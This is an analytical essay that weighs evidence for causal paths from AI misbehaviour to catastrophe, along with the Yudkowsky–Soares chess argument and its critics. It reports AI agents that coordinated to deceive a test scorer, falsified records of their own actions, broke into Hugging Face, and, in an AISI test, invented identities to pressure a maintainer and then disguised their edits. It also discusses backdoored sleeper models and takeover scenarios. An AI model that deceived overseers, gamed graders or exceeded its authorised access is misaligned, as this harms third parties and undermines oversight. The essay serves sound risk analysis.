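MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that they could weaken the link by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The link is therefore real in at least one model, but it depends on how developers present the task and so is less inevitable than a reader of the 2022 chain might suppose. In both experiments the researchers supplied the bad examples or the knowledge of how to cheat, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the same thing happens in normal development.

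### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Cotra and a colleague from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work to analyse.

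ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible. An agent given one of these tasks was looking for a way to cheat when it found it could leave messages for other agents. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used this as a message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without carrying out the attack. They did not hand it in because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. Hundreds of agents spent days planning deceptions to get past this check, which OpenAI had not set up, and some agents assigned work to others.

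On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day agents broke into the company's servers, mainly to look for records that would show how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active on the board when the attack began. Many stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

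METR judged motive from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. It examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and allowed each more than one motive. In their reasoning, 97 mentioned information about the scorer or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 sought shared credentials or infrastructure, and 21 aimed to help the other agents.

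The agents often recognised that they were doing something unintended. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server." Another decided the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but METR found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that did.

About 7% of the agents in METR's data falsified the record of some of their own actions, as small trials of a method for fooling the scorer. METR found much less reasoning about hiding from people, although some agents gave innocent-looking descriptions to malicious files at Hugging Face.

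Three people could not read all the material, so METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind about 5% of the attacking agents. METR caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The counts of motives are therefore rough, though the course of events is better established.

The agreed scope also left out how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs. Without that work, the intrusion is good evidence that agents from a leading developer will behave this way, but much weaker evidence that they do so for the reasons given in 2022.

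### AISI's 122 test runs

AISI had its own incident later in July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in the remaining 44 runs.

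In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained and potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

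The agents did not break out of their test environment. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. Some instructions also contained an error that led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within its limits. The error doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agents went out of bounds even though they had what they needed to succeed as intended.

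AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete the task, but it could not tell whether or when they understood that they were dealing with real people. An agent that deceives a character in what it believes is a fictional exercise has not shown that it is willing to deceive a real person.

### How far the incidents match the chain

There is good evidence for the link about a system understanding its own situation. The July agents reasoned about how OpenAI would score them and recognised that other agents were working in parallel, sometimes on identical tasks. They knew enough to act on, but they were wrong about the scorer and did not realise that they could already pass. That mistake determined most of what they did for several days.

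Cotra's story also requires a system that behaves well while people are in control so that it can act differently later. Ngo and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and co-authors, who deliberately trained models to behave well until a certain date and badly after it. The behaviour often survived safety training in the largest models. This shows that such a pattern can persist once it exists, but not that ordinary training creates one. Neither of the 2026 incidents required such a pattern, since the agents misbehaved during the tests themselves.

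The evidence on unintended goals is the hardest to interpret. The July agents' preoccupation with the scorer looks much like the fixation on a scoring mechanism that Ngo and colleagues described. But an agent whose only goal was to pass its assigned task could behave the same way if training had taught it to persist but not where to stop. This simpler explanation also fits AISI's incident.

It fits one feature of the July incident less well. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to gather information for the others. An agent pursuing only its own score would have had little reason to do this, unless it already expected to fail. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate might explain the behaviour, but METR did not investigate this. Whatever the cause, the agents' objectives concerned the tests they were taking. Nobody has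 shown that any of them had a goal extending over years or beyond its assigned work, the kind that most worried Ngo and colleagues.

Agents in both incidents sought resources or influence that would be useful for many goals. In July they collected credentials, took over an outside company's cloud workspace to reach the internet more easily, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. AISI's agent tried to gain influence over a person. These are mild examples of power-seeking, and the agents seem to have sought power for a narrow purpose. One of the main coordinating agents in July apparently lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to the test, but METR could not be sure because the agent's run ended soon afterwards.

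The sacrifices also complicate the common prediction that a system with almost any goal will try to keep itself running. When many copies share an objective, one copy can serve it by stopping. A developer who checks only for agents that resist being switched off could miss a dangerous group whose members don't resist.

### AI help in the laboratory

Example A, AI help with a biological attack, needs a different kind of check. The important link is whether a model enables an untrained person to do laboratory work they otherwise could not. A high score on a biology exam cannot settle this, because laboratory work also depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong.

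Hong and colleagues tested the link in a randomised trial published in February 2026. They assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025, and asked them to carry out laboratory tasks relevant to producing a virus. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant.

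These percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could have detected a very large benefit but could easily have missed a moderate one. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6. The result is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within a few weeks.

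The trial does not show whether newer models would do so, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026. It also does not cover people with some training, who might gain more from the same advice because they would know which questions to ask. It did not test the other links in example A, such as obtaining materials and spreading a pathogen.

### From a contained incident to a catastrophe

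People have observed several early links of the 2022 chain, but not the last ones. The table gives the evidence for each link and ends with the laboratory step from example A.

| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A system scores well without doing the task | AISI's tests for cheating, as reported by The Next Web | Observed repeatedly |
| Learning to cheat leads to wider misbehaviour | MacDiarmid and colleagues' training experiment | Observed only in artificial tests |
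| A system uses knowledge of its own situation | July agents' reasoning about the scorer | Observed, with serious errors |
| A system behaves well now in order to act differently later | Hubinger and co-authors' deliberately trained models | Related behaviour observed only in artificial tests |
| A system has a lasting goal beyond its assigned work | None from either incident | Not observed |
| A system gathers access and influence | METR and AISI | Observed, apparently as a means to finish a task |
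| A system stays out of human control for months | None | Not observed |
| The loss of control causes mass death or becomes permanent | None | Not observed |
| AI greatly improves a novice's laboratory work | Hong and colleagues' trial | Not found with mid-2025 models |

For the July intrusion to lead to the catastrophe in example B, the agents would have needed a way to keep running on machines OpenAI did not control. They did use an outside computer to send commands, but copying a large model there and paying for the computing power to run it is much harder. They would also have needed a reason to attack power and hospital systems, and the barriers later in the path would have had to fail.

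The barriers may also change. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system and says the system raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the Hugging Face breach occurred. Because OpenAI was testing its own safeguard against an incident it already knew about, the result is only modest evidence of how the system would handle the next one.

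The early incidents are not enough to estimate the probability of the later steps. If ten independent incidents had all ended without a catastrophe, that record would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any chance of catastrophe up to 26% per incident, including one in a million. Real incidents are also neither independent nor alike, because developers respond to them and the next one may involve a more capable model.

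Ngo and colleagues were least specific about this part of the path. They sketched one scenario in which people and companies gradually delegate decisions to AI assistants until the assistants are effectively in charge, and another in which AI systems design new weapons and gain access to the factories that can make them. The early signs they cited were users' romantic attachment to chatbots and a drug-discovery program that researchers had repurposed to design toxins, both far short of a system taking control of anything. They considered it an unacceptable risk to deploy power-seeking systems with human-level ability or above, even if nobody could identify how the systems would gain power, so this judgment did not rely on a path.

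### Whether artificial tests exaggerate

Sceptics can fairly object that the evidence comes from situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. Researchers trained models on insecure code or gave them instructions for cheating. Evaluators switched off filters, assigned impossible tasks and let agents run for days. AISI says that its conditions do not reflect how developers offer these models to the public, and that it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Neither the 12% sabotage rate nor the result of nine runs out of 43 can therefore be treated as the rate for ordinary use.

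The objection is weaker against the claim that such behaviour is possible. An artificial test can show that, just as a crash test shows what a car does in a collision without showing how often drivers collide. The July incident was also less artificial than the word "test" suggests, because Hugging Face was a real company, its servers held real data, and agents wrote that attacking it was outside their task.

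AI developers run very large numbers of agents in training and evaluation before they release anything, often with fewer restrictions than the versions customers get. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the July attack. If the danger lies partly in what happens inside companies, the conditions there are the relevant ones. AISI draws much the same lesson from its own incident.

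Some people argue that tests may understate the danger, because a system that recognises a test could behave better than usual. This is plausible, since GPT-4 could already tell whether news articles were too recent to have been in its training data. But people who make this argument need to say what result would count against it. If they treat bad behaviour in a test as confirming the causal chain and good behaviour only as a sign of concealment, testing can no longer check the chain. Researchers could instead compare a model's behaviour when it has strong signs of being in a test with its behaviour when it has few. If many careful comparisons found no difference, the worry about concealment should shrink.

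### If current methods stop short of human-level intelligence

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and Meta's former chief AI scientist, considers large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). His view contradicts an assumption that the later links depend on. He has long argued that a system needs an internal model of the physical world to predict the results of its actions, and that learning from text does not provide one.

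If he is right, Cotra's assumption that the training method keeps working as models grow is false, and her story has no path on the same-methods reading. His objection applies slightly less to Ngo and colleagues, because they allowed for improvements in network design as well as in scale. On the stepping-stone reading, a path could still exist, but the results in the table, alarming or reassuring, would be weaker evidence about the system it leads to. That system might not learn to cheat from its rewards, or might do so in ways that today's safeguards don't address.

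LeCun's view has much less bearing on harms that don't require human-level intelligence. The July agents made elementary mistakes about their own test and still broke into a well-known technology company. METR thinks the agents worked together to reach several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Someone who accepts LeCun's argument has good reason to lower Carlsmith's 65% estimate for the first premise, at least for systems built with current methods, but little reason to lower an estimate of the damage that large groups of present-day agents could do to computer networks.

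## Judging a claim that names the outcome but no path

Nobody has observed the final steps that would lead from today's AI systems to a catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares think this matters little, because a system far more capable than people would find some way to win, even if nobody can say how. A reader can't check this argument step by step, but can ask what supports predicting an outcome without knowing the path, and whether the same kind of support exists for AI.

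### The premises

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* separates "hard calls" from "easy calls", as Adler explains in his review. A hard call depends on details that a small change could upset. Two examples are whether superintelligence will grow out of language models and what steps it would take to kill people, and the book does not claim to answer either question. An easy call is about where a system ends up. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, although nobody can predict the movements of its molecules.

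The argument needs three premises:

1. Developers build a system far better than people at planning and acting in the real world.
2. Such a system reaches the outcome it aims for, even if people oppose it.
3. The outcome it aims for is one that people do not survive.

If all three are true, everyone dies, and nobody needs to know how.

The chess example supports the second premise. The website of If Anyone Builds It explains how someone can be sure of a result without predicting the moves that produce it. The rules of chess fix the consequences of every position, but no player can see them all. When a stronger player makes a surprising move, the weaker player learns that the position had consequences he had missed, and should expect a worse result. His forecast of the result therefore contains information that his forecasts of single moves do not. This state of knowledge is usually called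 Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes it as knowing that an agent's choices will achieve its goal without knowing what those choices will be or how they will achieve it.

### Why the prediction works in chess

Chess players have ratings, and the Elo formula turns the gap between two ratings into an expected score. If D is the stronger player's lead in points, that player's expected score per game is

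1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives about 0.99. According to TechSpot, modern Stockfish plays at a rating of around 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the top human player. By the formula, Carlsen at his best would score about one point in a hundred games. The true figure is uncertain, because chess programs earn their ratings mostly against other programs.

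The formula summarises the results of a huge number of past games and contains nothing about moves. That record is why the prediction is so safe. The prediction about the ice cube is safe because physicists have a well-tested theory of heat. A safe prediction therefore needs either a record of similar cases or a well-tested theory.

Even in chess, the formula becomes less reliable when the gap is very large. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal calculates a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen, but jokes that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk. When one player is overwhelmingly better at the game, that player's rare defeats come mostly from causes outside it, which the ratings don't measure.

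### Using the argument outside chess

The argument would apply to AI only if there were a measured gap in ability, a real contest between AI and humanity, and a fixed goal that the AI pursued.

There is no rating for the ability to steer the world. Developers measure how well a system does particular tasks, and the results are uneven. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, also misunderstood how their own test worked. Unevenness alone does not protect people. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes drawn positions that the program evaluates as wins because it has extra pieces, yet Stockfish still beats every human. A system's weaknesses protect people only if they affect the abilities that decide the contest, and nobody knows which abilities would decide a contest with humanity.

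The starting positions also matter. Chess players begin with equal armies, and Stockfish would lose its advantage if its opponent could remove enough of its pieces. People start with control of the power supply, the factories and the computers on which an AI system runs, and they can change the rules during the game. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a clever enough system would not reveal itself until it had overcome this disadvantage. That is possible, but it adds a step to the causal path, and chess gives no evidence about whether a system could manage it.

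People also disagree about how much intelligence helps in an unpredictable world. In the discussion under *when do brains beat brawn in chess*, one commenter argued that the "general Game of Life" is so far beyond human ability that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably decide it. Another replied that people act under great uncertainty, so greater intelligence may help only on average over a very long time. On this view, a much smarter person would still struggle to predict next year's weather, and might likewise gain little in a single struggle for world domination. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* makes the objection more generally, stating that errors accumulate as a forecast reaches further ahead, so past a certain point extra intelligence helps little.

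The objection is strong against a long secret plan that has to work the first time. It is weaker against a system that can easily try many things and adjust as it goes, because such a system needs only short forecasts. The July agents worked more like such a system, with hundreds of them sharing what they had tried.

There are also fields whose limits people understand well. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* gives the example of energy, where the physics is so constrained and well understood that anything a superintelligence built to produce power would probably be something humans had at least considered. The claim that a superintelligence "would find a way that nobody has thought of" is therefore less convincing about energy than about biology, where people know much less about what is possible.

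The largest difference between Stockfish and a superintelligence is the goal. Everyone knows Stockfish's goal because its programmers chose it. In a discussion under *chess bots do not have goals*, a defender of the analogy said that a superintelligence would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is among legal chess moves. Someone replied that developers train every AI system in a somewhat narrow domain, since no training environment is as complex as the world. A system might pursue a goal relentlessly in situations like those it trained on and behave less consistently elsewhere.

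Even complete relentlessness would support only the second premise. The chess example shows that a superior player achieves its goal, but not whether people would survive an AI achieving its own. For the third premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an advanced system's preferences are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Part of their reasoning is a counting argument that very few of the goals a system could have are compatible with human survival.

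segyges, in *counting arguments and ai*, objects that reasoning of this type proves too much. A phone's autocorrect also faces more options than it could ever check, yet it does far better than chance, because it does not work by checking them all. Training is likewise not a random draw from every possible goal. This leaves open whether training produces a goal that people can live with, but a count of possible goals cannot settle it. Evidence about what training does to a system's goals can, and the experiments with insecure code and reward hacking are a small start.

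### The charge that no evidence could refute it

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, attack the book's method most directly. They founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the answer. They concede that nobody could reasonably demand an existing hostile superintelligence as proof. They object that the theory makes no testable predictions about earlier systems, which leaves it "functionally unfalsifiable", and that its defenders explain each new result after the fact. They compare the method to theology.

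The book's online appendix cites real behaviour, including Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheating on coding tasks, and ChatGPT becoming extremely sycophantic after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares think one would expect such cases if AI systems had alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare, and that it fits human-like drives better because people also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

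They also reject the book's comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can adjust only the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter of the network directly. They consider gradient descent closer to how a person learns. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too, and they think a network's values can likewise be predicted fairly well from its training.

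Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness reveals little about its goals, because developers trained it to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings cookies to the office of planning to poison everyone. They argue that many goals are compatible with sharing cookies, but the sinister ones are implausible without specific evidence.

The comparison is only partly fair. People trust a colleague's cookies because they have long experience of colleagues who could have poisoned them and did not, but nobody has experience of AI systems that could have taken control and chose not to. Still, Barnett et al. are right that this lack of experience is not evidence of hostility. It leaves a person's estimate of the probability close to where it was, and changing that estimate requires an observation that the two theories predict differently.

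Researchers could test the theory from which the claim about superintelligence follows, though not the claim itself, by tracking how well safety fixes last over several generations of models. If Barnett and colleagues are right, problems should shrink as developers patch them, including in situations unlike those used for training. Fixes should instead fail increasingly often as systems gain ability and freedom if Yudkowsky and Soares are right.

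The essay appeared in November 2025, and events the following summer gave some support to each side. Nearly all the agents then active on the July message board joined the attack on Hugging Face, so serious misbehaviour is not rare in every setting. But Barnett and colleagues had said that the most plausible future risks are those with direct precedents, and named reward hacking as one. The July attack fits that view, because the agents were mainly trying to learn how to get past a scorer.

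#### One try or many

Much of the dispute is about whether people will be able to learn from mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their ideas only before an AI system is able to kill everyone, but the ideas have to work after that point, on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect no sharp line between these two periods. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but cannot take over the world, and argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range in which people can observe and correct problems. They add that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

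A gradual rise would help only if failures in the middle range were visible and survivable, and if the fixes still worked on the next system. The rise would also have to be slow enough to allow time for those fixes. In comments on *The Problem*, a statement of the case by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, a reader disputed its claim about how quickly AI moves past human level in a skill, citing chess, Go, mathematics and programming. A defender conceded that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". Chess programs took about thirty years to go from beating amateurs to beating the world champion in 1997. That would leave plenty of time for correction, but a rise over thirty weeks might not.

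Nielsen takes a position between the two. He calls the ordinary practice of fixing problems as they appear the best sceptical response, and says it has worked for thousands of innovations. But he doubts it will keep working, because it depends on capabilities improving slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

### Many unlikely paths

One can also argue for an outcome without relying on any one path by pointing to many possible paths. If ten independent paths each have a 1% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Showing that each path is unlikely is therefore not enough to dismiss the overall risk.

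That total depends heavily on the paths being independent. If they were fully correlated, so that all succeeded or all failed, the total would be only 1%. Most real lists fall somewhere between full correlation and independence. Suppose that every path requires an AI system that can evade human control, that the chance of such a system is 5%, and that each path then has a 20% chance of success. Each path still has a 1% chance overall, but the total is about 4.5%, and adding more paths can never raise it above 5%. In that case, the shared requirement is the best place to intervene, because removing it blocks all ten paths.

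A long list of paths should not persuade a reader by its length alone, because an author can turn one path into ten by describing ten viruses that the same person might release. A reader can check whether the dangers are separate by asking which single measure would block the most entries.

Nielsen's version of the argument starts by asking whether nature allows a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such a technology exists the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nielsen's candidates include an engineered virus, easily made nuclear weapons, and mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Superintelligence could speed up the discovery of all these technologies, and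 of others that nobody has listed.

Nielsen's candidate recipes share a cause, rapid scientific progress available to many people, but they have different barriers, so controlling uranium does not stop a virus. The total risk is therefore likely to be higher than for one path and lower than for independent paths. Nielsen admits that neither he nor a sceptical friend can prove their suspicions about whether such a recipe exists, because the question is too far from existing evidence.

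#### How researchers divided the probability in 2021

In a 2021 survey, researchers in AI safety and governance disagreed widely about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked them to suppose that AI had caused one, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios included a takeover by a single superintelligence, a gradual takeover by systems that seek influence, a slow drift towards goals that are easy to measure, war, and deliberate misuse. No scenario was the clear favourite among the 75 respondents, who also gave substantial weight to scenarios that were not on the list.

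The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates ChatGPT and today's agents. It also cannot show that a catastrophe is likely, because the question assumed that one had happened. The spread of answers is compatible both with the sceptical view that nobody had a convincing path and with the worried view that people shouldn't relax when one scenario starts to look implausible.

### What nuclear engineers learned about incomplete lists

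Nuclear engineers faced the completeness problem half a century ago. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, led by Norman Rasmussen, which used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk from American power reactors. It put the chance of a core melt at roughly one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

The commission then asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In 1978 the group supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They pointed out that no set of event trees and fault trees can be mathematically complete. An analyst can at most give good reasons to think that the omitted sequences add little to the risk.

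In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators mistakenly believed the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation reached the public.

The study had identified part of the path to the accident, though people sometimes cite the accident as proof that the experts missed it. It had included small losses of coolant and rated them an important source of risk, but had paid much less attention to the possibility that operators would misunderstand a leak and turn down a safety system that was working. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake with a similar valve, at low power and without damage, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

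The attack on Hugging Face was similar. A list drawn up beforehand might well have included "an agent in a security test attacks an outside company", but probably not hundreds of agents sharing a message board and attacking because they wrongly believed they faced a strict scorer. In both cases a mistaken belief, held by operators in one and by AI agents in the other, connected events that looked harmless separately.

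The completeness problem does not show how much risk the missing paths contain, so it cannot justify an arbitrarily high figure. Past incidents can provide a rough estimate. If a third of the serious incidents in some field had followed paths that nobody had listed, an analyst could multiply the total for the listed paths by 1.5. AI has few incidents to count and no catastrophes, so any such correction would be crude, but it would be better than assuming that the missing paths add nothing. Even nuclear engineers, who had detailed drawings of every reactor and years of operating experience, left out something important.

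### How much a failed search should reassure

Suppose a team looks for a path from AI to some catastrophe and finds none. How much this should lower concern depends on how likely the team was to find a path if one existed.

Let the starting probability that a real path exists be 10%. Suppose also that the team has a false-alarm rate of 10%, so that when there is no real path it wrongly reports one in a tenth of cases. If the team would catch a real path half the time, finding none leaves a probability of

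(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 5.8%.

The first product is the chance that a path exists and the team misses it. The second is the chance that there is no path and the team reports none. The table also covers a better search, a very poor one, and what follows when the team reports a path.

| Chance that the search catches a real path | Probability of a real path if the team finds none | Probability of a real path if the team reports one |
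|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |

The poor search provides no evidence, because it reports a path equally often whether or not one exists. When the good search finds no path, the probability that one exists falls to about an eighth of its starting value. Even if a team catches nine in ten real paths, about half of the paths it reports will be false, because real ones are rare.

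These figures give the chance that a path exists, and the chance that events follow it is lower. A second search helps only if it can find what the first one missed. With a catch rate of 50%, a second independent search that also found nothing would reduce the 5.8% to 3.3%. If both teams began from the same list of familiar weapons, as the RAND researchers did with three known dangers, the second search would add much less.

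The chance that a search will find a path to harm, if one exists, differs greatly between subjects. In one encouraging case, Nielsen recounts, scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria recognised the danger, published a warning in 2024 and publicly gave up the work before anyone had built one. When the harm depends on a system much cleverer than the people searching, the chance of finding the path is probably low, so a failed search should barely lower the estimated risk. This also makes the claim of danger harder to test, and it is no reason to raise the probability assigned before the search.

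One way to estimate the rate is to test a search team on a past accident its members have never heard of. An organiser could describe the conditions before the accident, ask the team to list the ways things could go wrong, and see how often they find the real one. Murray and colleagues did something similar on a very small scale when they hid false probabilities among the figures they gave a reviewer.

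#### The British government's "few plausible routes"

The British government made a claim of this type in October 2023, in a paper published shortly before its summit on AI safety. It wrote that many experts considered an existential threat from AI very unlikely, with "few plausible routes" to becoming real, but that there was not enough evidence to rule the threat out.

"Few" does not mean "none", so the calculation for an empty search does not apply directly. One plausible route with a 5% chance is worse than ten with a 0.1% chance each, so the number of routes alone does not measure the risk. The remark was also a report of expert opinion, not of a search with a known method, so a reader cannot tell whether the catch rate was nearer 10% or 90%.

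A reasonable person who read the remark in 2023 could have lowered their estimate somewhat, since informed people had presumably given the matter some thought. The remark deserves less weight now. AI agents of the kind that attacked Hugging Face did not yet exist, so a path through them was harder to see. Someone who wants to rely on the same judgement today should ask for a new search that includes such agents.

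### Stories about experts who were wrong

People who distrust failed searches for a path often cite Ernest Rutherford and Leo Szilard to argue that even when the best expert alive sees no path, someone may find one the next day. In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. Soon afterwards he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, in which an atom absorbs one neutron and releases two, so the process multiplies.

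People tell this story because the expert was wrong. To learn how often such denials fail, we would need every case in which leading experts saw no path to a danger or an invention, including those forgotten because nothing happened. In the same field, however, physicists working on the atomic bomb in the 1940s correctly calculated that it would not set fire to the atmosphere. Sceptics also choose examples that suit them. Nielsen notes that people who dismiss the danger from AI often think of earlier panics over the "population bomb" and the Y2K computer bug. Y2K is a poor example, because programmers had spent years fixing the bug before the date arrived.

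The details of Szilard's story also make it a better example of someone taking a small precaution on the strength of an incomplete path than of a danger that nobody could foresee. He filed patents on the chain reaction in 1934, before he knew which element would sustain one, and later assigned one of the patents to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Scientists in Germany discovered the fission of uranium in late 1938, and the first bomb exploded in 1945, almost twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

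In a related story that Nielsen uses, Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy's mistake shows that expertise in a neighbouring field can mislead, which is a good reason to ask whether an AI expert who dismisses a biological path knows any biology. It does not show that unknown paths are common, because the scientists on the project had by then worked out the path to the bomb in great detail.

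Each story proves that the experts' catch rate in the table is below 100%, which everyone should already accept. One memorable failure cannot show whether the rate is 50% or 90%, and the remaining probability differs almost fivefold between those two rates.

### Asking how humanity survives

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deliberately leave open how an AI system would destroy humanity. They argue that when analysts describe how this could happen, people naturally call the description speculative. They therefore ask those who expect humanity to survive to explain how, and suggest that these explanations may be just as speculative.

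The three philosophers find four main survival stories, each with its own difficulty:

- Technical plateau: science never produces AI powerful enough to threaten humanity. The rapid progress so far and the money spent on it count against this. Millions of AI systems with roughly human ability might also be dangerous without any superintelligence.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans research into such AI. Everyone would have to agree, while each country or company had a reason to continue.
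- Alignment: powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying people. Competition for resources, and human attempts to control AI, could bring those goals into conflict with ours.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying them. Every method passes through something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch.

Humanity survives if any one of the four works. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues try several sets of numbers.

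| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Favours alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Favours a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The estimated chances of destruction run from one in ten thousand to almost two in three, so the method does little to narrow the disagreement. Cappelen and colleagues say the strong optimist's chance of survival is 6,561 times the pessimist's, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's chance of destruction to the optimist's. Their chances of survival are 99.99% for the optimist and about 34% for the pessimist, a ratio of only about three.

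They still conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They reason that someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must give alignment and oversight together at least a 75% chance to keep the chance of destruction below 5%. They think the difficulties make that much confidence hard to defend.

The 5% figure depends heavily on the inputs. Raising the moderate optimist's four estimates from 50% to 60% lowers the result to 2.6%, and reducing them to 40% raises it to 13%. Few people could defend choosing 50% over 60% for any of these stories, especially over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues have in mind. Such a long period also raises the total risk, since a constant risk of one in 10,000 per year adds up to about 26% over three thousand years. Their definition of destruction also includes a drastic fall in population and the loss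 of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so their figures aren't directly comparable with estimates of extinction by 2070 or 2100.

A list of survival stories can also be incomplete, which makes the risk look greater than it is. Cappelen and colleagues mention some unusual cases, such as several hostile AI systems that hold each other in check, and they allow for an extra term for "other survival stories". If that term had a 50% chance of success after the other four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would halve. Listing only paths to destruction tends to make the risk look smaller than it is, so an analyst who makes both lists can compare the two errors.

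Sceptics carry the burden of proof if they accept the argument's second premise, that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it. They must then explain what will prevent that outcome. Sceptics who doubt the premise can reasonably reply that it needs its own evidence, and that people have survived most technologies without being able to say in advance how they would.

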